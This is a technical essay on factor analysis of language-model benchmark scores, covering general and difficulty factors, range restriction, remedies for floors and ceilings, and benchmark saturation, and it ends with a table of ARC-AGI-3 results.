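A first eigenvalue of 4.89 implies an average correlation of about 0.78 between the composites. Because each composite averages about 11 datasets, a correlation of only 0.24 between single datasets is enough to produce this. If the 67 datasets were analysed separately, the first component would then explain about 25% of the variance. This calculation assumes that all datasets correlate equally. If datasets correlate more strongly within domains than between them, the correlations between datasets in different domains must also be higher than 0.24 to produce the same eigenvalue, and the first component would explain more than 25% of the variance.

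Each dataset score in AGC-Bench comes from at most 50 questions, so averaging the scores removes some random error. But it also hides real skill at particular kinds of creative task.

In a smaller part of the same study, Beaty and colleagues gave 80 models and 201 people the same five creative tasks, such as inventing uses for a brick. They measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on both the number of tests and their average correlation. For the models, alpha was 0.64 across the five separate tasks, compared with 0.96 across the six composites. If the tests in each set were equally correlated, the average correlation would be about 0.26 for the tasks and 0.80 for the composites. The first component would then explain about 41% of the variance in the five tasks, roughly half its share for the composites. The five tasks also use different scoring from most of the 67 datasets,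 so averaging may not account for the whole gap.

The composites also leave only one column per domain in the score matrix, although Beaty and colleagues wanted to know whether creativity is general or specific to domains. An ability specific to humor can't form a factor, because there is no second humor score to correlate with the first. The loadings of 0.87 to 0.94 leave 12% to 24% of each composite's variance for domain-specific ability and noise combined. Beaty and colleagues contrast their result with CreativityPrism, a 2025 study that kept nine tasks separate and found higher correlations within its three domains than across them, though with only 17 models.

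A shared scoring method can also strengthen the general factor. When Beaty and colleagues used only the 40 datasets scored by formulas, such as exact matches, the first component share was 73.6%. For the 23 datasets scored by other language models, it was 85.5%, even though each composite averaged fewer datasets. By the formula above, the average correlation between datasets would be about 0.20 in the first set and 0.50 in the second. The judging models may give higher scores to the same qualities in every dataset, or the judged datasets may have more in common, since open-ended writing is hard to score any other way. Beaty and colleagues emphasize that each set gives a single factor, which shows that the factor doesn't depend on either scoring method alone.

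Averaging can also strengthen components after the first. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a benchmark of function calling, in which models use software tools. The second component accounted for 26% of the variance in category scores but only 5% in answers to single questions. Category averages remove what is specific to a question but keep what several categories share, and they give small categories as much weight as large ones. Composites therefore hide a group factor when all its tests go into the same composite, but can reveal one that several composites share.

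### Do broader batteries yield more factors?

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) is an early example of a study with a narrow battery. It drew on about 100 public models and used their scores on standard benchmarks, instead of the computing power used in training, to predict performance on complex tasks. Kearns counts seven benchmarks in its score matrix. The first principal component accounted for about 80% of the variance, but the study kept the first three because the extra components could improve the predictions. It did not test whether they represented separate abilities.

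Sha and Zhao used a measure called effective dimensionality, which doesn't require a decision about where to stop counting. It divides the square of the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. If one component has all the variance, the result is 1, and if k components share it equally, the result is k. For p tests that all correlate at r, it becomes

effective dimensionality = p / (1 + (p − 1)r²).

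Effective dimensionality, like the first component share, mainly restates the correlations between scores. Sha and Zhao calculated it for 22 benchmarks and leaderboards with more than 8,400 model evaluations. The six scores on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had an effective dimensionality of 1.7.

The six studies compare as follows:

| Study | Models | Battery | Method | Dimensions | Variance accounted for |
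|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* | About 100 | 7 standard benchmarks | Principal components | 3 kept for prediction | About 80% by the first |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis, Kaiser criterion and an 85% variance threshold | 8 uncorrelated factors | At least 85% by all eight |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 standard benchmarks | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 1 factor | 75% |
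| Sha and Zhao, leaderboard analysis | 4,576 | 6 benchmarks | Effective dimensionality | 1.7 | 76% by the first |
| *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* | 83 | 8 Danish tasks | Factor analysis, Kaiser criterion and parallel analysis | 1 factor | 75% by the first component |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 67 datasets in 6 composites | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 1 factor | 81.5% |

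The batteries with six to ten tests give one dominant dimension, while the one with 44 gives eight factors. Part of this difference follows from the Kaiser criterion, which keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1. If the first component explains 75% of the variance in eight tests, the other seven eigenvalues add up to only 2, so a second component passes only if it explains more than half of the remaining variance. With 44 tests and the same 75%, the remaining eigenvalues add up to 11, so several components can pass.

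The rule was also lenient for a sample of this size. By Braeken and van Assen's formula, random data with 44 tests and 60 models produce eigenvalues of up to about 3.4. Parallel analysis might therefore have kept fewer than eight factors. One of the eight, social and ethical judgment, has no loading above 0.38, so it explains at most about 14% of the variance in any task.

Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number. They removed a random 30% of the models five times, and all eight factors reappeared with little rotation. This is some evidence that the factors are not just noise, although the reduced samples shared most of their models. The solution also forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so a general factor cannot show up as correlations between them. The eight factors here and the single factor in another row of the table can therefore describe data that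 are more similar than the counts suggest.

*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* provides a better comparison, because it applies one method to five batteries. Two of them come from ScandEval, a set of language tests, and cover the same number of models:

| Battery | Models | Tests | First factor's share | Factors by Kaiser criterion | Factors by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
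| Danoliterate (Danish) | 83 | 8 | 93% | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish only | 199 | 8 | 88% | 1 | 2 |
| ScandEval, all languages | 199 | 24 | 77% | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite | 90 | 10 | 78% | 2 | 2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 | 6 | 97% | 1 | 2 |

(These shares are percentages of the variance that the factors explain, not of all variance, so the 93% for the Danish battery is compatible with its first component share of 75%.)

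Increasing the number of ScandEval tests from eight to 24 lowered the first factor's share from 88% to 77%. The Kaiser criterion gave one factor for eight tests and two for 24, but parallel analysis gave two for both. HELM Lite produced two factors with only ten tests, so the number of tests doesn't fully explain the number of factors.

Covering more topics does not guarantee more factors either. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, covers 14 subjects from biology to economics, but Sha and Zhao found that scores on these subjects correlate at 0.95 on average. For 14 tests with that average correlation, the formula gives an effective dimensionality of 1.1, which matches their result. A researcher who entered the 14 subjects as separate tests in a factor analysis would get a very strong general factor and almost no information about other abilities.

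Sha and Zhao found much more variety in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. A sample of 100 tasks that use a single software library, pandas, had an effective dimensionality of about 18, and a sample of 100 tasks from seven libraries had about 19. The effective dimensionality fell to about 10 when they chose the 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of passes and failures across models. In this benchmark, variety came from differences in which models could solve each task, and the library hardly mattered.

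These high values overstate the number of abilities, partly because pass-or-fail scores are noisy. One version of the full set had an effective dimensionality of 29, but only eight components exceeded those from shuffled data. When Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, only the first component reappeared reliably, though the second was marginal. A broad set of questions can therefore have many small sources of variation but few stable factors.

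Broader batteries tend to give more factors, but an ability adds a group factor only if several tests measure it and rank the models differently from the other tests. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, because MMLU-Pro correlates at 0.96 with BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, changed it by 0.30. IFEval measures something the other five benchmarks mostly miss, but instruction following cannot form a group factor because the battery has only one test of it.

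### Tests that the standard batteries lack

The ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* all load above 0.76 on a single factor. The study used benchmarks that are widely used to measure intelligence or practical ability and had scores for more than 100 models. These criteria exclude new and unusual tests, which are the most likely to rank models differently.

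The same study adapted three human psychological tests and gave them to ten models, in both text and image versions. In Raven's matrices, a model has to complete a pattern. In a spatial working memory test, it has to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes it has ruled out. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it has to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning.

The average score on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. The result suggests that the new tests reflect much of the same general ability, although averaging the scores tends to raise the correlation.

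Scores on the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, but only six models had both scores, and the confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. If the correlation stays high with more models, adding a third test of this kind could produce a visual reasoning factor that could not be found with the original ten benchmarks.

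Tests that seem to require similar skills do not always produce correlated scores. The study paired the card sorting test with a task-switching benchmark because both seem to require flexibility, but their scores correlated at only 0.24. It also paired the working memory test with questions about long passages, and those scores correlated at 0.43. With ten models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Adding three tests with the same label would therefore create a group factor only if their scores also correlated.

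Requiring complete data can also narrow the set of benchmarks. Krakauer reported that the first component explained 90% of the variance, but that analysis included only the five benchmarks with complete scores. In a wider comparison, HumanEval, a coding test, had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro wasn't one of the five, so this pair could not lower the first component's share. But some correlations in the wider comparison were calculated from as few as five models, so a value near zero could be due to chance.

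### Is the general factor the same in every battery?

Spearman argued that the choice of tests hardly matters for measuring general intelligence, an idea he called the "indifference of the indicator." If every test reflects a general factor plus something specific to that test, the specific parts cancel out as the number of tests grows. Two long and varied batteries should then rank people in almost the same order, even if they share no tests.

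Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just One g*, tested whether the choice of mental tests changes the general factor. They used scores from 436 adults who had taken three batteries of tests, designed by different psychologists with different ideas about what intelligence includes. They extracted a general factor from each battery and estimated the correlations between the three factors, which were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

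A 2008 follow-up by Johnson and colleagues compared five test batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. The general factors again correlated at 0.95 or higher, except for some correlations involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as 0.77. This exception fits Spearman's reasoning, because that test consists of four very similar tasks with abstract figures, and the specific parts of such similar tasks do not cancel out. The choice of tests seems to matter little only when a battery contains varied tasks.

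No one appears to have run the same test on language models. It would require giving the same models several broad, independently designed batteries and extracting a general factor from each. Ilić's comparison of separate ten-test sets has a similar form, but both sets came from the same leaderboard and consisted mostly of MMLU subjects, so they were more like two halves of one battery.

Several studies have compared overall scores from different batteries, which is a weaker test. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, the overall Danish score correlated at about 0.5 with two English leaderboards. The comparisons covered only 12 and 15 models, and the confidence intervals reached 0.8.

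Beaty and colleagues had more data, with 80 models scored on both their main creativity battery and the five tasks they also gave to people. The two rankings correlated at 0.56, and one small model, Ministral 8B, rose from 69th place to third. Imperfect measurement lowers such a correlation, and correcting for it by dividing 0.56 by the square root of the product of the two alphas (0.96 and 0.64) gives about 0.71. This is still well below the 0.99 that Johnson and colleagues found in people, so two batteries with the same label can rank models quite differently. The result does not refute Spearman's claim for language models, because the batteries differ in scoring as well as in tasks, and five tasks may be too few for their specific parts to cancel out.

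Spearman's claim also concerns only the general factor. Two batteries could produce the same general factor and still have different group factors, because group factors depend on which abilities each battery measures with several tests. Even if Johnson and colleagues' result held for language models, it would not account for the difference between the three factors in HELM and the eight in Maimon and colleagues' tasks.

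### Success and dispositions

These batteries mostly score success, such as choosing the right answer or writing code that works. They don't measure how persistently a model pursues a goal or whether it is willing to manipulate a user, so those dispositions can't load on any factor. A general factor that accounts for 80% of the variance in these scores gives no information about what a model tends to do with its abilities.

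BBQ and TruthfulQA come closer to measuring dispositions, because biased or false answers could reflect a tendency as well as a lack of skill. But they also score the share of acceptable answers, and in HELM they load on the same factor as school mathematics.

Different instructions can also change the same model's score. Beaty and colleagues asked 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective," and creativity scores rose by 1.40 standard deviations of the within-model differences. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in ten models raised scores by only 0.34 on the same measure. A model can therefore score low because it was not told to do what the test measures.

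To study dispositions with factor analysis, researchers would need to record how often models choose an action when they are capable of either taking it or refusing. They could add several such measures to a battery of ability tests and see whether the new measures load on the general factor or form separate factors.

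## How can a floor or a ceiling create a factor or hide one?

The correlation between two tests depends on their difficulty as well as on the abilities they measure. If a test is so easy that most models get nearly everything right, or so hard that most get nearly everything wrong, its scores no longer reflect the differences between those models. Tests of similar difficulty fail to distinguish between the same models, so they can correlate more strongly with one another than with the rest of the battery and form a factor that looks like a separate ability. Psychologists call this a difficulty factor. Floors and ceilings can also hide a real group factor.

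### The curve that links ability to score

An item response curve gives the probability that a test-taker of a certain ability answers a question correctly. Kearns uses a standard version with three parameters:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))).

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, α sets how steep the curve is, and c is the probability of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 for a question with four options. The curve is S-shaped: nearly flat just above c, steep around β and flat again near 1.

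For a four-option question with α = 1, a model that moves from half a unit below the difficulty to half a unit above it raises its chance of success from 53% to 72%. The same one-unit gain in ability raises the chance only from 96% to 99% if the model starts three units above the difficulty, and from 26% to 29% if it starts four units below.

Kearns assumes that all the questions in a benchmark are equally difficult, so the expected benchmark score follows the same curve as for a single question. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which makes the curve longer and less steep. The floor also varies between tasks. Kearns uses 19 BBH tasks whose questions have between 2 and 19 options, so a model that only guesses would score 50% on some tasks and about 5% on another.

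A flat curve matters because scores also contain random error, which can swamp small differences. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, measure how well a question separates models by its Fisher information. Their curve has a fourth parameter, an upper limit on the chance of success, since even very able models may miss a badly written question. If that limit is 100%, the formula becomes

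information = α²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P).

For the same four-option question, this gives:

| Model's ability relative to the question's difficulty | Chance of success | Information | Standard error of ability from 100 such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units below | 29% | 0.006 | 1.3 |
| Equal | 63% | 0.150 | 0.3 |
| 3 units above | 96% | 0.033 | 0.5 |

The floor is worse than the ceiling here because lucky guesses add noise to the scores of weak models. Without guessing, the two ends would be equally uninformative.

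### How one ability can produce two factors

Suppose six models take two tests of the same ability. The answers are open-ended, so guessing hardly helps. The models are numbered from weakest to strongest:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 30 | 60 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Hard test | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

The models average 77.5 on the easy test and 22.5 on the hard test. The squared deviations add up to 3,637.5 for each test, and the products of the deviations add up to 1,837.5. The correlation is therefore 1,837.5/3,637.5, or 0.51. Neither test ranks a weaker model above a stronger one. The correlation is low because the easy test cannot separate models 4 to 6 and the hard test cannot separate models 1 to 3.

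Now suppose the battery contains three identical copies of each test. The first two eigenvalues are 3 + 3 × 0.505 = 4.52 and 3 − 3 × 0.505 = 1.48, and the other four are zero. Two eigenvalues exceed 1, so the Kaiser criterion gives two factors even though there is only one ability. After an oblique rotation, the easy tests load on one factor, the hard tests load on the other, and the factors correlate at 0.51. A researcher might well name them "basic knowledge" and "advanced reasoning".

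Adding more models would not solve the problem. If thousands of models showed the same pattern, the threshold in parallel analysis would fall to about 1, and parallel analysis would keep the second factor too.

The first component's share of the variance doesn't settle how many abilities the tests measure either. It is 75% in this example, which has one ability, but it would be 87% for two abilities that correlate at 0.9, each measured by three tests with loadings of 0.95. Hattie makes the same general point in *Methodology Review*, a survey of ways to check whether a test measures one thing. A set of questions that measures several abilities can have a larger first component than a set that measures one.

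### Difficulty factors in psychology

Psychologists had met this problem by 1941, when J. P. Guilford factor-analysed a test of pitch discrimination and found a factor whose loadings changed steadily with the difficulty of the questions. One possible explanation was that people use different abilities to hear large and small differences in pitch.

The same year, Ferguson (1941), in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*, gave a statistical explanation. The more two questions or tests differ in difficulty, the lower their maximum possible correlation. Suppose nine of ten models pass an easy question, and only one of those nine passes a hard one. The results are consistent with a single ability, but the correlation is only 0.11, the highest possible with those pass rates. Ferguson concluded that differences in difficulty show up as additional factors, and advised researchers to build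 batteries from tests of roughly equal difficulty. Bond (1994), in *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, finds this explanation of the pitch results more convincing than Guilford's.

Tests of unequal difficulty tend to produce a spurious factor even when each score adds up many questions. *The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests* (1944) found this by deriving the covariance between two long tests. *The Effect of Difficulty and Chance Success on Correlations between Items* (Carroll, 1945) found that ordinary correlations tend to fall as tests become less similar in difficulty, and also examined the effect of guessing.

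McDonald (1967), in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, explained that the extra factor comes from fitting straight lines to curved relations. Ordinary factor analysis assumes that each score rises in a straight line with the factor. If the true relation is a curve, the line leaves a remainder, and tests whose curves bend the same way have similar remainders. What these remainders share then appears as a second factor.

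In the six-model example, the second "ability" is almost exactly the square of the first. If the models are equally spaced in ability, a straight line accounts for 74% of the variance in each test, and a quadratic term, which depends on the square of ability, accounts for another 24%. The easy test's curve bends downwards and the hard test's bends upwards, so their quadratic terms have opposite signs and reduce the correlation to 0.74 − 0.24 = 0.50, close to the actual 0.51.

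McDonald found the same thing in real data from Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test. One factor's loadings closely followed the subtests' average scores, and this factor corresponded to the quadratic term in a solution with a single ability. Hattie describes a later study in which one factor with a linear and a quadratic term fitted Raven's matrices much better than one or two ordinary factors did.

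However, the direct cause of a spurious factor is a curved relation between scores and ability, not the difficulty of the tests. Hattie reports that a 1974 simulation study by McDonald and Ahlawat found no spurious factor when scores rose in a straight line with ability, even if the tests differed in difficulty. Curved relations can produce one even when the curvature has nothing to do with difficulty. McDonald and Ahlawat therefore proposed calling them "factors due to nonlinearity". In benchmark scores, curvature and difficulty usually go together, because a test's difficulty determines which part of the S-curve the models occupy.

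One simple way to look for such a factor is to compare its loadings with the tests' average scores, as McDonald suggests. Another is to use an index based on the pattern of second-factor loadings. Tucker, Humphreys and Roznowski (1986) tried this on simulated data in *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items*, and found the index more accurate when difficulties were widely spread than when they were bunched.

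A researcher can also plot the models' values on the two components. In the example, the second component is the difference between a model's easy and hard scores, which is 25, 55, 85, 85, 55 and 25 points for the six models. The weakest and strongest models get the same value, so the points form an arch. If a second ability varied independently of the first, the points would scatter instead.

Neither check is conclusive. McDonald warns that easy and hard tasks may differ in kind, and McDonald and Ahlawat found that a factor whose loadings follow difficulty is not necessarily spurious. If hard mathematics problems require planning that easy ones don't, a factor for the hard problems would describe a real ability, and its loadings would still follow difficulty.

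### Range restriction

Correlations also fall when a sample contains only similar test-takers, an effect called range restriction. Suppose two tests correlate at r across all models, and a researcher keeps only models with a narrow range of scores on the first test. If u is the standard deviation of that test among the remaining models divided by its standard deviation among all models, the new correlation is

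r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

If the correlation is 0.90 and the spread shrinks to 30% of its original size, r′ is 0.53. The formula assumes a linear relationship between the two scores, with equal scatter around the line at every level.

A ceiling has a similar effect without removing any models. The three strongest models in the example all get the same score on the easy test, although their scores on the hard test differ by up to 60 points. The formula can't correct for this, because it requires a linear relationship between the two tests' scores, and a ceiling makes that relationship nonlinear.

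Range restriction weakens the general factor in particular. Suppose that all tests correlate at r because of one general factor, and a researcher selects models so that their spread on this factor shrinks to u times its original size. The shared part of each test's variance falls from r to u²r, while the specific part stays at 1 − r. The new correlation is

r′ = u²r / (u²r + 1 − r).

With 12 tests that correlate at 0.73, the average in Ilić and Gignac's data, halving the models' spread on the general factor would lower the correlation to 0.40 and the first component's share of the variance from 75% to 45%. Group factors unrelated to the general factor would keep their full spread and so make up a larger part of the remaining variance. A study of only the strongest models could therefore report a weaker general factor than a study of all models, even if the same abilities underlie both sets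 of scores.

### How a real factor can disappear

In the previous section, three coding tests formed a group factor. They correlated at 0.95 with one another and at 0.5 with five other tests. Suppose we replace the coding tests with much harder versions of 100 questions each, on which models average 3%. The models still differ in coding skill, but their true scores now have a standard deviation of only one percentage point.

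Random error has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points (√(0.03 × 0.97/100)), so only about a quarter of the variance in each test still reflects skill. The correlations among the coding tests fall to about 0.24, no higher than their correlations with the other five tests (0.25). Their loadings on the group factor drop from 0.67 to about 0.34. With a modest number of models, a researcher would probably not detect the factor, even though coding is as distinct an ability as before.

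If every model scores zero on a test, the test has no variance and its correlations are undefined, so the researcher has to drop it. Researchers may also drop tests that still have some variance, as Ilić did when too many models scored near chance. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but any ability that only the dropped tests measured can no longer form a factor.

A floor can also make two different abilities look alike. Suppose four of six models score 5% on both a hard mathematics test and a hard coding test. The fifth scores 40% in mathematics and 70% in coding, and the sixth scores 70% in mathematics and 40% in coding. The tests rank the fifth and sixth models in opposite orders, but the scores on the two tests correlate at 0.76 because both models score far above the other four on each test.

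Similarly, the very high correlations between tests on Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor could partly reflect the gap between a few strong models and all the others.

### Is Ilić and Gignac's group factor a difficulty factor?

Ilić and Gignac reported a general factor and a group factor for reading, writing and domain knowledge. Here are their 12 tests in order of median score:

| Test | Median score (%) | Skew | Correlation with HellaSwag | Correlation with GSM8K |
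|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 82.0 | −1.04 | – | 0.58 |
| US history | 79.2 | −0.32 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Winogrande | 79.1 | −0.49 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| European history | 70.5 | −0.28 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Miscellaneous knowledge | 58.6 | −0.32 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Law and ethics | 57.0 | −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Health | 54.0 | −0.11 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Algebra and statistics | 37.7 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
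| Elementary and high school mathematics | 33.3 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 31.4 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Elementary mathematics | 29.3 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | 8.6 | 1.05 | 0.58 | – |

Ilić and Gignac classified HellaSwag and GSM8K as tests of the same ability, fluid reasoning. But HellaSwag correlates at only 0.58 with GSM8K and at 0.95 with Winogrande, a sentence-completion test that they classified under reading and writing. HellaSwag and Winogrande are both fairly easy, while half the models score below 9% on GSM8K. HellaSwag has a long tail of low scores (negative skew) and GSM8K has a long tail of high ones (positive skew). Their skews are almost equal in size, much like those of the easy and hard tests in the six-model example.

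The group factor follows the same division. The six tests of reading, writing and domain knowledge that load on it have medians between 54% and 79%. The solution's 44 degrees of freedom imply that a seventh test also loads on it, probably HellaSwag, which correlates strongly with the other six. If so, the factor includes every test with a median above 50% and excludes the five harder ones, all mathematical. The three correlated residuals also join pairs of tests with similar medians: HellaSwag with Winogrande, the two history tests, and two of the mathematics tests.

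The group factor may therefore reflect difficulty rather than knowledge. The way factor scores change with model size fits this reading. Scores on the general factor kept rising, though more slowly, up to about 80 billion parameters. Scores on the group factor rose sharply up to 10 to 15 billion parameters, then fluctuated and declined slightly up to about 45 billion, and showed no clear trend after that. A difficulty factor would behave roughly this way, because larger models would at first gain mostly on the easier tests, and later those scores would level off while the mathematics scores continued to rise. But real knowledge could also stop improving with size, for example if the largest models had seen too little training data.

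The correlations among the harder tests are evidence against the view that all 12 tests measure one ability and differ only in difficulty. If that were true, the five mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with one another than with the seven easier tests, but both correlations average 0.64. Most of the mathematics tests are short, and random error lowers their correlations. Correcting for this with the published reliabilities gives averages of about 0.75 with one another and 0.71 with the easier tests, which is still a small difference. The mathematics tests must differ from one another in some way besides difficulty, such as the skills they require or the format of their answers.

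The table can't separate difficulty from content, because every mathematics test is harder than every other test. A better check would split each subject into easy and hard questions and enter the two halves as separate scores in the factor analysis. If the group factor reflects difficulty, easy mathematics questions should load on it and hard history questions should not. If it reflects knowledge, all the history questions should load on it, whatever their difficulty. A researcher could also plot the scores on the group factor against those on the general factor and look for an arch. Ilić and Gignac's data and scripts are public.

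### Remedies for bounded scores

A logit transformation tries to undo the S-curve before the factor analysis. Kearns, who applied it to the BBH scores, inverts the item response curve, so that a benchmark score B becomes

B′ = β + (1/α) log((B − c) / (1 − B)).

The values of α and β only shift and rescale the result, which does not affect correlations, so a researcher needs only c to calculate them. Kearns would have preferred to fit the curve and the factors together. But the analysis also allowed for the effect of model size, and Kearns found no available program that could do all of this at once.

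The transformation helps only partly in the six-model example. With c = 0, it raises the correlation from 0.51 to 0.64 and lowers the second eigenvalue from 1.48 to 1.08. That is still above 1, so the Kaiser criterion still counts two factors. The transformation stretches the scale near its ends, but the three models that scored 95% on the easy test remain tied.

Taking the logit of chance-corrected accuracy magnifies random error in scores near chance. On a four-option test, it makes the difference between 26% and 27% about 13 times as large as the difference between 60% and 61%. A model that only guesses will score below chance about half the time, and the logit of such a score is undefined. A perfect score has no finite logit either. The researcher has to drop or adjust these scores, and that choice can change the correlations.

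McDonald describes a more basic limit. A researcher can choose only one transformation for each test, but 12 tests form 66 pairs. In general, no set of 12 transformations will make all 66 relations linear.

Rank correlations don't require choosing a curve. In the example, the rank correlation is 0.87 and the second eigenvalue falls to 0.39, so the Kaiser criterion gives one factor. The example suits this method unusually well because models at a floor or ceiling have exactly the same score. In real data, their scores would differ slightly by chance, and ranking would turn these small differences into differences of one or more ranks.

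Factor analysis for censored scores treats a score at a limit as a bound. In the example, 95% on the easy test would mean "at least 95%" and 5% on the hard test would mean "at most 5%". The method then estimates the correlation the scores would have without these limits, usually by assuming that the uncensored scores follow a normal distribution. This should move the estimate towards 1, the correct value in this example.

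But no model in the example has an uncensored score on both tests. If the tests measured different abilities that diverged only among the strongest models, the data could look the same, and the method would still suggest one ability. The method also works best when the floor or ceiling is an exact score. Models that guess on a multiple-choice test score a little above or below chance, so the researcher has to decide which models are at the floor.

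Item-level analysis uses the answers to single questions instead of total scores. Ordinary correlations between right-or-wrong answers are a poor starting point because Ferguson's limit affects them most. The guide *Dimensionality Assessment* notes, however, that factor-analysing them does not always cause problems. Carroll recommended tetrachoric correlations, which assume that a normally distributed variable lies behind each question and estimate the correlations between these variables. In principle, this removes the effect of difficulty.

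In practice, guessing distorts tetrachoric correlations. Tucker and colleagues add that the random error in these correlations varies widely with question difficulty, and more so when a battery contains both very easy and very hard questions. A perfect correlation can then appear by chance. Tetrachoric correlations can also be inconsistent with one another, which gives the correlation matrix negative eigenvalues that no real set of variables could produce.

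Item response methods fit a curve to each question, so they can account for guessing and difficulty, but they need many models. Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, with only 12 right-or-wrong answers per question, one from each model. When they repeated the analysis on random parts of the data, the parameters correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the original ones. The estimates therefore do not depend much on which questions are included, but 12 other models might give different curves.

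Their method also assumes that all questions measure one ability, so it cannot show whether they measure more than one. To count factors, a researcher would have to fit curves that allow for several abilities and compare how well they predict new answers, as Hardy and colleagues did. Even then, a question that every model answers correctly does not show how the models differ.

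## What has benchmark saturation done to the factors found since 2023?

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score about the same on it. The newest models' scores then vary less, which weakens the correlations between benchmarks. Researchers also replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones that older models were never tested on. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance was much lower among models released after September 2024, and argued that general capability is splitting into specialized abilities. The smaller variation in scores could explain much of that drop.

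### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from the reports that AI developers publish with new models. For each benchmark they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. If the scores are proportions and the benchmark has n questions, their standard error for the gap is

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n),

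and their saturation index is

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The five best scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, run from 98.2% to 99.2%. The standard error of this gap is 3.4 points, so the gap is 0.30 standard errors and the index is 0.92.

Akhtar and colleagues call a saturation index high if it is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 have an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

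The count of 29 depends on an unusual choice in the formula. The ordinary standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate. With the ordinary formula, MATH-500 has a standard error of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, which counts as low, even though a gap of 1.4 standard errors is still not statistically significant. Across all 60 benchmarks, the rankings from the two formulas have a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same category out of five, so the ranking is more dependable than the count.

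When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the benchmark properties together, age and test size predicted saturation most consistently. The trend with age alone is weak and not statistically significant, with 43% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Larger tests are less saturated, partly because adding questions lowers the saturation index even when the scores stay the same. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

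A benchmark can also stop separating the best models well below 100%. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are about 79%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the same index to different kinds of task. The saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks levelled off far lower. Majumdar suggests that no model can fully satisfy writing tasks because they depend on tastes that the prompt does not specify. Faulty scoring can also keep top scores below 100%, because some programming tests reject solutions that work.

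A logit transformation does little for such low plateaus, because it barely stretches scores around 79%.

The index describes only the top five models, whereas a factor analysis uses every model in the score matrix. When MATH came out in 2021, the best model in its paper scored 6.9%. Scores on this kind of problem would therefore span more than 90 points in a study that includes models from 2021 onwards, but only one point in a study of the current top five. Range restriction would be severe only in the second study.

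### From floor to ceiling in eight months

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts a model into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. According to *VISTA* (2026), ten people tried each game for the first time, and the organizers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Frontier models scored under 1% at launch, as the foundation reported in its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Later scores depended heavily on the setup, the software that connects the model to the game and stores its notes:

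| Date | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |

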